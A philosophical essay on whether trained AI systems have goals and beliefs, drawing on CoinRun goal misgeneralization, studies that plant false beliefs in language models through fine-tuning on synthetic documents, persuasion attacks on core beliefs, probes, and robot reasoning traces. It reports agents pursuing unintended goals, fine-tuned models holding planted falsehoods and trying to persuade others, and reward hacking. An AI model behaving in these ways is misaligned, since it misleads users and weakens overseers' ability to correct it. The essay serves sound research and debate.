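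The trained agent reliably reached the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation while it pursues something other than what earned the reward. If it had got stuck or run into a saw, its skills would have failed instead.

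Counting the coins collected can hide the failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

These agents are now outdated, and we can't use them to judge how capable present systems are. They remain useful because they are simple enough for researchers to change one thing at a time. For example, an agent that runs to the end might be heading for the wall there or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall.

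| Supposed goal | Coin beside the end wall, as in training | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes wherever the coin is |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Goes through the wall |
| What the agent did | Ran to the end | Usually ran to the end | Went through all 114 times it reached the wall |

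The network also had a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come, and an actor, which chose the moves and learned from these estimates. When the researchers tested the critic on 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate typically peaked just before the agent reached the wall, yet the actor kept going. The reward was for the coin, the critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and the actor moved right, so it is hard to say which of these, if any, the agent wanted.

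### How training can miss the goal

In the training levels, running right always led to the coin, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues expect agents in this position to learn whichever goal is easier to learn. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to train agents that could get coins placed anywhere.

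*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a few unusual levels matter. In its example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose the mouse scores between zero and one point in each maze, and the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of a thousand. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most a thousandth of a point on average. If the designers accept any mouse that comes within a hundredth of a point of the best possible average, they will accept this one.

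More generally, let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals require different actions, and let ε be the shortfall that the designers tolerate. If α ≤ ε, some way of acting passes training but pursues the wrong goal perfectly afterwards. The theorem shows only that the designers' standard doesn't rule out such a mouse, not that training will produce one.

Their remedy is to train the mouse on the mazes in which it falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. A mouse that ignores the cheese will get more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the failure. In their experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The method assumes that the designers can create the unusual mazes and that the reward is correct in them.

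Sometimes it isn't clear what the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. They count this as a failure only if the agent was meant to collect lines. A designer who had thought only about yellow lines might have no view about yellow gems, but the agent would still have to choose between the two objects.

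*Institutional AI* (2026) still treats studies like these as the most direct evidence that goals emerge spontaneously in training. In one of its examples, an agent learned to visit spheres in the correct order by following a red partner. When the partner took a wrong order, the agent followed it and ignored signs that it was losing reward. But talk of emerging goals can overstate what the experiments establish. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not show that their network had learned to search for ways to achieve a goal of its own. It may have learned a large set of habits that usually move it to the right.

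### What the designers wanted and what they did

The CoinRun agent is a counterexample to the simplest form of the designer view, because the fact that its designers wanted it to get the coin does not explain why it runs past the coin.

The agent turned out as it did because of its training levels, whatever the team wanted. A defender might point out that Langosco and colleagues were looking for a failure of this kind, so in a sense they did get what they wanted. But the coin was already at the far right in the original game, and a team that sincerely wanted a coin-collector could have used the same levels and ended up with the same agent. Scattering the coins would have produced a different agent, even if the team's aim had stayed the same.

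The defender can retreat to the more plausible claim that what the designers did explains the agent's behaviour, even if what they intended does not. This is true, since they chose the levels, the reward and the training method. But in the same way, a baker's forgetting the yeast explains why his loaf is flat, even though he wanted it to rise.

A trained agent can pursue something its designers did not intend without having beliefs, just as a loaf of bread can turn out differently from what its baker intended. We can't predict the agent's behaviour from the designers' intentions alone, so we have to look at how training shaped it. Whether training gave it anything like a belief is a separate question.

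### Dretske on learning and belief

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives learning a central role in answering that question. It relies on the distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Lockery and Stich (1989) illustrate in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* with a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever led the friend to connect the thermostat to the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps he wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or perhaps he did it as a joke.

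In the garage, the friend's own beliefs and wishes explain the wiring. Dretske wanted a case in which nobody does the wiring, and he found one in animal learning. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. From the start, some state of its brain comes on with the light. Dretske says this state indicates the light, as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth. At first the state has no effect on the rat's paw, but it gradually comes to control the pressing because the rat gets food when it presses with the light on.

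The state gained this control because it indicates the light. According to Dretske, it thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and can then misrepresent by coming on in the dark. He regards a state with this history as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one. The rat now presses the lever when the light comes on partly because of what the state indicated.

Something similar may have happened in the CoinRun agent. Some pattern of activity in the network presumably indicates that a saw is close, and jumping at such moments helped the agent survive until it reached the coin. If training gave the pattern control over jumping for this reason, on Dretske's theory the agent has a simple belief that there is a saw ahead. The agent could succeed in training without using a pattern that indicated the coin, so such a pattern was less likely to gain control over the agent's movements.

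Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains that for Dretske a basic desire for food is a tendency to form links like the rat's when food follows. In CoinRun, the training program supplied this tendency by strengthening whatever led to the coin. Once the researchers stopped training the agent, it formed no new links. On this account, the finished agent would have beliefs about saws but no basic desires, although we would naturally describe it as pursuing the end of the level.

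According to Beckermann, Dretske once held that people can respond to what a symbol means, while machines respond only to the symbol. Beckermann objects that even in people, a symbol's meaning has no effects of its own. A person's behaviour is instead affected by her associating the meaning with the symbol, which animals can also learn to do.

When Dennett told him about the survival robot, Dretske replied that we could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. However well the engineers foresaw the robot's surroundings, they would still have assigned the functions they built in. For its states to mean something independently of the engineers, the robot would have to learn from its surroundings. By this standard, the CoinRun agent is a better candidate for having beliefs than a warehouse robot whose engineers wired in every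 response.

### When does learning stop?

Fodor objected that Dretske's theory needs a sharp line between learning something and using what one has learned, and he questioned whether learning has a definite end. If sunlight sometimes triggers the rat's state while the rat is still learning, the state may acquire the function of indicating either the lamp or sunlight. It would then not be an error when sunlight triggers the state later. To say that the state indicates only the lamp, Dretske has to treat the episodes with sunlight differently from those that gave the state its meaning.

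The same difficulty arose over whether Jones's thought is about horses or about anything that looks like a horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this difficulty the disjunction problem.

The CoinRun agent's training stopped after 200 million steps, and the researchers tested it afterwards, when the network no longer changed. This gives Dretske the line between the learning period and what follows that Fodor thought he lacked, but the line is still somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers could have stopped earlier or resumed training later. An agent also seems able to make mistakes before training ends, for example by jumping at a harmless shadow halfway through. And knowing when training ended doesn't tell us what a state is about, because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end of the level were together throughout training.

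Another objection is that the designers chose the reward. The coin mattered only because they gave it a value of ten, so any meaning the agent acquired might still seem to come from them. But an experimenter also decides that the rat will get food for pressing the lever when the light is on, and this doesn't make her the source of the meaning of the rat's state. She doesn't need to know which state of its brain will come to control its paw. The comparison isn't perfect, because she didn't make the rat like food, whereas the designers decided what would count as a reward for the agent. That difference seems to matter more for the agent's goals than for whether one of its states is about a saw.

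Dretske's theory also leaves out unlearned behaviour. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without practice. Dretske accepted that, on his view, the cuckoo has no beliefs about the eggs, because he thought there were no innate beliefs. Dennett replied that if trial and error within one life can give a state its meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to as well.

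This problem arises for machines whenever somebody copies a trained network. Suppose engineers train one robot for a year and then load its network into a hundred others. The hundred robots react to saws exactly as the first one does, but none of them has ever learned anything. If only the first robot believes that there is a saw ahead, knowing which robot has the belief doesn't help anybody predict what the robots will do. Dretske could say that the copies inherit the functions of the original, but he would then need to explain why a cuckoo can't inherit functions from its ancestors.

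Ludwig thinks we would still be comfortable citing reasons to explain the behaviour of someone who, a little like Swampman, had existed for only five minutes. This suggests that when we ask why someone did something, we aren't asking about their history of learning. He also points out, as Moore and Botterill later did, that how people act on a belief depends on what else they believe and want. So it is hard to see how a belief could have got its content by coming to control one particular movement.

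Ludwig's deeper objection is about timing. On Dretske's theory, a state acquires its content only when it gains control over a movement because of what it indicates, so having that content can't explain how it gained control. In CoinRun, the pattern gained control over jumping because it correlated with saws, and we can say this without mentioning what the pattern means. A defender might reply that mentioning the content is a convenient way to point to that earlier fact. Ludwig answers that it would then be a mystery why we don't just mention the fact itself.

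Lockery and Stich view Dretske's account more favourably. They think it fits what was known about the biology of conditioning but misses essential features of human thought. They argue that the kind of representation he identified is still useful in animal psychology, and that we shouldn't dismiss it for being a poor model of human belief. Similarly, the CoinRun agent may have states with the function of indicating saws, and we could explain its jumps by those states, without it having anything much like a person's belief that a saw is dangerous.

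### Two explanations of one jump

If the designers and the training already explain the agent's behaviour, its own states may seem to have nothing left to explain. Jaegwon Kim argued in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989) that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Suppose one investigator says a wiring fault was enough to burn down a barn, and another says a lit match was enough. If both claim to have the whole explanation, we will suspect that one is wrong or that the two causes are connected.

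But explanations compete only if they explain the same thing, and these explain different things, as Diana's plan and Ernie's judgment do. The agent jumped when it did because a saw came close and the network registered it. The training explains why saws make it jump, and the researchers' purposes help to explain why it was trained at all. The designer view therefore can't use Kim's principle to exclude the agent's present states.

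Kim's principle poses a greater problem for another pair of explanations, the network's calculations and a belief about the saw. The calculations seem to explain the jump completely, leaving nothing for the belief to explain. But the same problem arises for people. Ludwig raised his arm to turn on his computer because he wanted to write a paper, and presumably nerve impulses also explain why his arm went up. *An Idle Threat* (1999) defends the view that mental events can be causes because they are physical events. Kim and others had objected that, if mental features can't be reduced to physical ones, they make no difference to what those events cause. Whatever the right answer is, the problem is not a special reason to deny that machines have beliefs.

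### Pursuing a goal or rolling downhill

So far, I have said that the CoinRun agent "pursues" the end of the level without asking whether this is more than a manner of speaking. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. Suppose that a system has followed a path τ. It may be an agent with some goal *R*, or it may be a device *d*, meaning a fixed set of responses. The test calculates how probable the path is on each hypothesis:

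*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over the possible goals

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over the possible devices

Here η is the prior weight given to each goal or device. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more probable, on average, under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis.

The researchers tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, using paths they had generated themselves. Some paths led straight to the square where the goal used to be. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that these came from an agent, the same as for paths that reached the real goal. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 0.0674. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complicated settings, so there are no such figures for CoinRun.

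*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition leaves "low reward" undefined. How much reward is too little depends on what somebody wants from the system. By contrast, the comparison between agents and devices doesn't refer to the designers' wishes, so a system can count as goal-directed even if it doesn't do what they intended. But being goal-directed in this sense doesn't require beliefs. A marble in a bowl rolls to the lowest point from wherever we release it, so a test like this could classify it as an agent too.

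List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a stricter standard for agency. He defines an intentional agent as something that acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. He considers the objection that talk of agency is only a useful heuristic for what are really mechanical devices. He replies that its usefulness is evidence that the agency is real, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Unlike Dennett, he treats this usefulness as a sign of agency, not as what agency consists in.

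Like Putnam, List argues that a correct description of the machinery doesn't make a psychological description false. For him, the description that matters is the one that identifies the states that make a difference to behaviour. For example, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes him to raise his arm if he would also have raised it in similar circumstances with that intention, and wouldn't have raised it without the intention.

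This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks that having an algorithm rules out agency, but it gives only modest support to the claim that the CoinRun agent has agency. An engineer can predict most of what the agent does by saying that it runs right and avoids obstacles, without ascribing any beliefs or desires to it. The critic looks more like a desire in List's sense, since he allows a desire to be a ranking of states or an assignment of values to them. But in the test, the critic's values were highest at the wall and the agent went straight through it, so the critic did not control what the agent did.

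In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Those that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can do something we might reasonably call acting for reasons. The CoinRun agent learned which moves to make but did not search ahead through a model of the level, while Winfield's robot A looked ahead but had learned nothing. On Butlin's view, a system that did both would have a better claim to act for reasons than one that had only learned habits.

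What the system had learned would still matter. Suppose that engineers train a warehouse robot by rewarding it for every hour it goes without damage, in a building where all the overloaded shelves are on the left. The engineers want it to learn to avoid harm, but it might learn only to stay on the right. A worker might still say that it believes harm should be avoided. In a building with the overloaded shelves on the right, though, it would park underneath them.

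## Language models given false beliefs on purpose

Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting coins, and it learned to run to the right. Other researchers pick a false claim, train a language model to accept it, and then test how far the model treats the claim as true. They know what they tried to teach, and they can compare the model with a copy that didn't get that training. Whatever the training leaves in the model is a good candidate for a dispositional belief, because it stays there when nobody is using the model, just as the nurse keeps her belief about bleach while she sleeps.

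### How to teach a model a falsehood

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text by giving every possible word a probability. A chatbot answers a question by adding one likely word after another. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. If most cake recipes in that text say to bake at 350 degrees Fahrenheit, training makes "350" a likely next word at that point in a recipe, without anyone entering the temperature as a fact.

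Further training can change this. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers use one language model to write thousands of articles, textbook passages and academic papers from an imaginary world in which bakers use 450 degrees. They then train another model to predict these documents. It has to learn to predict "450" in recipes, and anything else the documents connect with that temperature, such as darker crusts. After training, the model runs on its changed weights, without access to the documents.

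*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with two others, using 24 false claims. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, so nothing in that data could contradict them. Others were false reports of earlier events, or plausible technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible claims contradicted basic knowledge. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it weakens with the square.

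The simplest method was to put the falsehood in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The team had a language model write twenty prompts that were as convincing as possible and kept the one that worked best. Another method, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights so that the model associates a subject with something new, such as the best temperature for cakes with 450 degrees. The team also fine-tuned the model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped to stop the model from bringing up its new claim in unrelated conversations.

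### Does the model only repeat the claim?

A model that had only memorised a sentence about cakes could repeat it when asked. Slocum and colleagues therefore set tasks that depended on the claim but did not mention it. They asked for control code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which should be higher if hot ovens wear out sooner. This is close to the test of breadth for human beliefs.

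Prompted and fine-tuned models both did well, but less well with the most implausible claims. The false law of gravity even affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The edited models did badly, and often picked up one consequence of a claim without connecting it to the rest. The scores for recent events are harder to interpret, because the true events were surprising and the original model already tended to favour the false versions.

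When the team trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of one description instead of on varied documents, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but used the claim much less in other tasks. So a model can learn to state a claim without acquiring most of the other dispositions that go with believing it.

The team then tested whether the models would keep the false claims under pressure. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Fine-tuned models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model, though they gave up the most implausible claims more readily. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, a model's reasoning mentioned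 that 350 degrees is commonly recommended, but its final answer was still 450.

To check whether the fine-tuned models were only pretending, the team told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It answered direct questions much as a fine-tuned model would, but did poorly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. This is evidence against the simplest kind of pretence, but it doesn't rule out a more persistent kind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that worries about role-play apply to planted beliefs as much as to any others.

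Finally, the team tested the models with probes. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that uses the numbers active inside a model as it processes a sentence to predict whether the sentence is true. The team trained probes on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the planted claims. In both prompted and fine-tuned models, the probes usually classified the planted falsehoods as true and the corresponding truths as false.

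A stricter test gave a different result. The team planted twenty false claims and twenty true ones in a smaller model, added twenty subjects they had not altered, and looked for a single pattern that separated falsehoods from truths across all 60 subjects. For each subject, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probe caught most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the fine-tuned ones about recent events and three of the five about earlier events.

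| Method | Does the model use the claim in other tasks? | Does it keep the claim under pressure? | Do its internal states resemble those for known truths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually | Often not | On the ordinary probe, but not on the stricter one |
| Editing selected weights | Rarely | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Usually | Usually, except for the most implausible claims | On the ordinary probe; on the stricter one, only for the most plausible claims |

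A model may still believe the planted claims even if a probe can pick them out. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have responded partly to how normal a statement was. Similarly, someone might be able to tell which of your beliefs came from a sensational newspaper, even though you hold them all sincerely.

The model with the false law of gravity is harder to classify. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the team asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel describes Juliet as in between believing and not believing, and he could say the same of this model.

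### One model for any falsehood

Fine-tuning requires a new round of training for every set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single small model, Qwen3-8B, to treat as true whatever appeared between two special markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, placing the relevant claim between the markers before each document, and tested it on claims that were not in the training data.

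An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it had read it. An employee who says "according to the memo, the office is closed on Friday" hasn't committed herself to the memo being right. On simple questions, the success rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on a hundred claims, and 86 per cent after ten thousand. But when a user pushed back, the model gave up the claim more easily than models fine-tuned on a single claim.

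Sutradhar and Roger also checked how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's intermediate states while it answered. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. In the trained model, they appeared about as strongly for a false claim as for a true one. In a further stage of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores. They admit that this makes the scores harder to trust, since they had trained the model on what they were measuring.

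### Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel gives five conditions for a language model to have a belief*, whether or not the model is conscious, and admits that they are imprecise. The fine-tuned models in *Believe It or Not* come fairly close to meeting them.

| To have the belief*, a language model must | What the fine-tuned models did |
|---|---|
| Consistently state the claim when someone asks about it directly | Usually gave the false answer to open questions |
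| Often state it, or things that fit it, when it bears on another topic | Used it in code, recipes and advice |
| Rarely deny it, deny what plainly follows from it, or profess ignorance | Usually missed the error in a text that stated the claim, though the gravity model could find it |
| Commonly draw conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing | Adjusted estimates that depended on it |
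| Keep these dispositions fairly stable unless new evidence turns up | Usually kept to it through four turns of debate |

Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as a sign of depth, but a model that held on to the 450-degree claim whatever evidence it was shown would be dogmatic. Schwitzgebel's condition requires only that the belief* not change without good reason, so it allows for change in response to new evidence.

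In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models did not generally meet his conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes told him that waffles were better than eggs and sometimes the opposite. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed iron as one place to the right and cobalt as two, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He did not think it had a belief* about this. He found the models much more consistent on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and thought this was probably enough for belief*. Those models are now old and his questions were not a survey, but his distinction between topics on which models answer consistently and topics on which they don't does not depend on these examples.

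His nursing robot has a more ordinary kind of false belief* when it goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, after someone has moved them. When it can't find them, it starts to search or calls for help, whereas a cruder machine might hold out an empty hand to the patient. Psychologists use a similar set-up to study whether young children understand that other people can be mistaken.

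The robot had this belief* all night, even if it was charging and processing nothing about pills. Nobody meant to give it a falsehood. Its record of where the pills were was true when stored and became false later. The robot went to that drawer because the pills had been there and it had kept a record of this. Its designers' intentions can't explain why it went to that drawer and not another, because they wanted a robot that keeps track of pills but had no idea which drawer these pills were in.

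### Talking a model out of what it knows

Schwitzgebel notes that Anna Sokol, Marianna Ganapini and Nitesh Chawla are more sceptical, even about common knowledge. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), they chose five claims that people rarely give up, including that the Earth is round and that two and two make four, and tried to talk models out of them. A user might say that friends should trust each other, and ask the model to show its trust by agreeing that the Earth is flat. Or the user might get the model to admit that its convictions are only statistical patterns in its training data, and then argue that it can't be sure about the Moon landings.

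Every model from October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Some models from February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship and pointed out flaws in the user's premises. But these models also gave way in the end, mostly to philosophical arguments about whether they could know anything. At the point of giving way, no model said that it couldn't answer the argument but would keep its view anyway. Sokol and colleagues think a model with a core belief would respond like that.

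The study tested whether a model could be made to give way, not how often it would. The user kept going for twenty turns, and the researchers ran each conversation five times. They counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it agreed with the user or suspended judgment in any of the five runs. Nobody tested people in the same conversations, and some people might say that the Earth is flat to end a conversation with a persistent stranger. The results give good reason to doubt that these claims were fixed points for the models, but weaker reason to deny that the models had the belief* that the Earth is round, because Schwitzgebel requires only fair stability.

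Models also differ a good deal in how easily they adopt false answers. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) tested six models in group discussions. Two of them, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B, each knew 85 per cent of a set of facts beforehand. With three attackers present, HY3 ended up with the false answer on 25 per cent of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80 per cent. We can't tell from a correct answer at the start how firmly a model will hold to it.

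Inconsistency is a particular problem for interpretationists. If a model acts in opposite ways when someone rewords a problem, no single set of beliefs will predict both actions well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers had no systematic way to test whether ascribing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do in new circumstances, and sets out a framework for testing this.

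### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Because a model may say things it doesn't believe, researchers may want to read its beliefs from its internal states instead. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for wanting to. For example, a model might answer questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its trainers have no record of whether the sun was shining, so they can't check its answers about sunshine directly. One model might learn to give its own best guess and another to say whatever its trainers would judge to be true, and both could get perfect scores in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest model, even if the feedback is always correct.

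A researcher looking for beliefs inside a language model needs criteria for identifying them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state should mostly match the facts on subjects the model knows about. This isn't enough, because a probe might find a state that correlates with truth in its training examples but tracks something else, such as whether most people would agree with a sentence. That probe would do well on capital cities and badly on popular myths.

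Coherence means a model's states should fit together. If the model gives rain a probability of 70 per cent, it should give no rain 30 per cent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* argues that coherence isn't enough, since many different patterns inside a model are likely to roughly satisfy such rules. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), models can often estimate whether their answers are correct, but recent research suggests that the probabilities they report break basic rules of probability.

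Uniformity means that the same kind of state should mark what the model takes to be true about cooking, geography and physics. A researcher who found such a state could use it to find out what the model believes about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that some theories of belief do not require internal representations. A dispositionalist would accept a model that handled cooking and physics in completely different ways, provided it acted appropriately in both.

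Use requires the model to rely on the state when it answers. A probe that only reads the state can't establish this, because a model might carry information it never uses, like a programmer's comment in a robot's code. To find out, a researcher would have to change only the state and see whether the answers change.

Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier been pessimistic about the whole approach. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, they demonstrated failings in two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B and gave conceptual reasons to expect more trouble. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) have argued that methods for finding beliefs in internal states are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. This is compatible with Friedl and colleagues' proof that behaviour in training can't guarantee honesty. One can accept the proof and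 still think that behaviour is what makes an internal state worth calling a belief.

### Agents with a diary

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of belief, language agents can have beliefs. These agents combine a language model with a memory and some means of acting. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each resident has a "memory stream", a file in which the program records in English what the resident observes. The language model picks out the memories that seem important or relevant, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day. One resident began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went around the town inviting the others and asking what they would like to do at the party.

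According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidates for beliefs in such an agent are the sentences in its memory stream. These sentences affect what the agent says, does and concludes, so a dispositionalist who doesn't require feelings should accept them as beliefs. An interpretationist should too, because it is hard to make sense of those conversations without mentioning the party. For a representationalist, the stored sentences are obvious candidates. Schwitzgebel does require feelings, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if aliens arrived on Earth, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

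The weakest step is the inference from the stored sentence to the dispositions. A sentence in a file has no effect until the language model selects it and acts on it, and the model may fail to do either, as Ben failed to use what he had read about the bridge. One well-organised party is not much evidence of how the agent would behave in other situations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) also treats dispositions to act as a separate question from representation, arguing that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation.

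Comparing prompting with fine-tuning gives this worry some support. A memory stream reaches the language model as text, much as a system prompt does, and the prompted models used their claims widely but often dropped them under pressure. The prompted models are not quite comparable to the residents of Smallville, though, because Slocum's prompts mostly had to overcome what the model already knew, whereas nothing in a model's training contradicts a note that a neighbour has agreed to come to a party.

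### Whose belief is it?

*Believe It or Not* describes an attempt to make a model take 450 degrees to be the normal temperature for baking cakes. The researchers' intention explains why they wrote the training documents and why the weights changed. In Dretske's terms, the intention is part of the structuring cause of the model's behavior, while a user's request for oven code is the triggering cause. But the researchers had the same intention when they edited selected weights directly, and the edited models hardly used the claims. The intention therefore can't explain why the models behaved differently. The explanation has to include what each method left in the model.

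If anyone or anything in the experiment believed that bakers use 450 degrees, it was the model. Ziff might say the belief belongs to the designers, but the researchers knew that bakers use 350.

A defender of the designer view could compare the researchers to a novelist who invents a baker with a false belief that neither she nor anyone else holds. But the novelist has to remember the baker's belief whenever she writes a new scene, whereas the researchers didn't write the model's oven code or work out its bakery budgets. Most of these tasks looked nothing like the training documents, so something in the model had to carry the claim from one task to the next. Whether it counts as a belief depends on the theory, but it, rather than the researchers' intentions, plays much of the role that a belief would play.

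We would say much the same about a person. Suppose a pastry chef tricks his apprentice, Lena, by giving her a cookbook in which he has changed all the temperatures. The trick explains why she believes cakes need 450 degrees, and that belief explains why she sets her oven to 450 at home on Sunday, when the chef is asleep and has forgotten the trick.

But Lena's first cake will probably burn, and she will start to wonder whether the book is wrong. The language model can write recipes indefinitely without ever baking one. To discover the mistake as she does, it would need an oven, a way to sense the results, and some means of learning from them.

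Lena would also care who had written the book, but the source of a claim seems to matter little to a model. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to credit the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody, and this made almost no difference. Clear and consistent repetition mattered much more, and it typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before a model began to favour a false claim. Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned on a single false claim also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, whereas Lena could believe something false about baking and remain just as sure that Hogwarts is made up.

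### From cakes to harm

Slocum and colleagues planted isolated factual claims, and they say that some uses of the method in AI safety may require normative beliefs instead. Suppose engineers wanted the warehouse robot's language model to believe that harm should be avoided. They could train it on thousands of documents from a world in which everyone takes care not to hurt anyone. It might learn to expect people to avoid harm without believing that they should, just as someone who has learned what the people of a foreign country consider shameful can predict their behaviour very well without sharing any of their values. The factual claim about cakes doesn't raise this problem, because a model that expects bakers to use 450 degrees in every relevant situation has more or less the belief that the researchers wanted.

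*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to a test of this kind. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at a task. The paper tested a fine-tuned model's opinions about such cheating and how favourably it rated examples, as well as its factual claims. According to the full title, fine-tuning on documents did not protect the model from the wider misbehaviour that can follow when training rewards it for cheating.

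## Robots that write out their reasoning before they move

The false claims that researchers plant in language models are candidates for standing beliefs. Some robots now write a sentence about the scene in front of them shortly before they move, and that sentence is an obvious candidate for an occurrent belief.

Suppose the warehouse company buys one of these robots. A crate slips, and the robot writes in its log, "A crate is about to land here. Harm should be avoided. Move two metres to the left." The robot's occurrent belief that harm should be avoided could be the written sentence, the pattern of activity inside the network at that moment, or a conscious judgment. The pattern could occur without the sentence, and both could occur in a robot that isn't conscious of anything.

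### From camera image to movement

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a system with two models, an orchestrator and an action model. The orchestrator takes in camera images and a person's request, and plans in words. If someone asks it to pack a suitcase for London, it can check the weather forecast and then write "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model uses that instruction and the camera images to control the robot's arms.

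Before the robot moves, the action model can write a "thinking trace" that breaks the instruction into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket, and sometimes into smaller ones, such as moving the gripper to the left. The model then uses the trace as part of its input text when it produces the movement.

In one trial, a humanoid robot was putting objects into a white bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The next sentence in its written reasoning was about picking up the bottle with the left hand. Like that sentence, an occurrent belief should appear when the scene changes and fit the action that follows.

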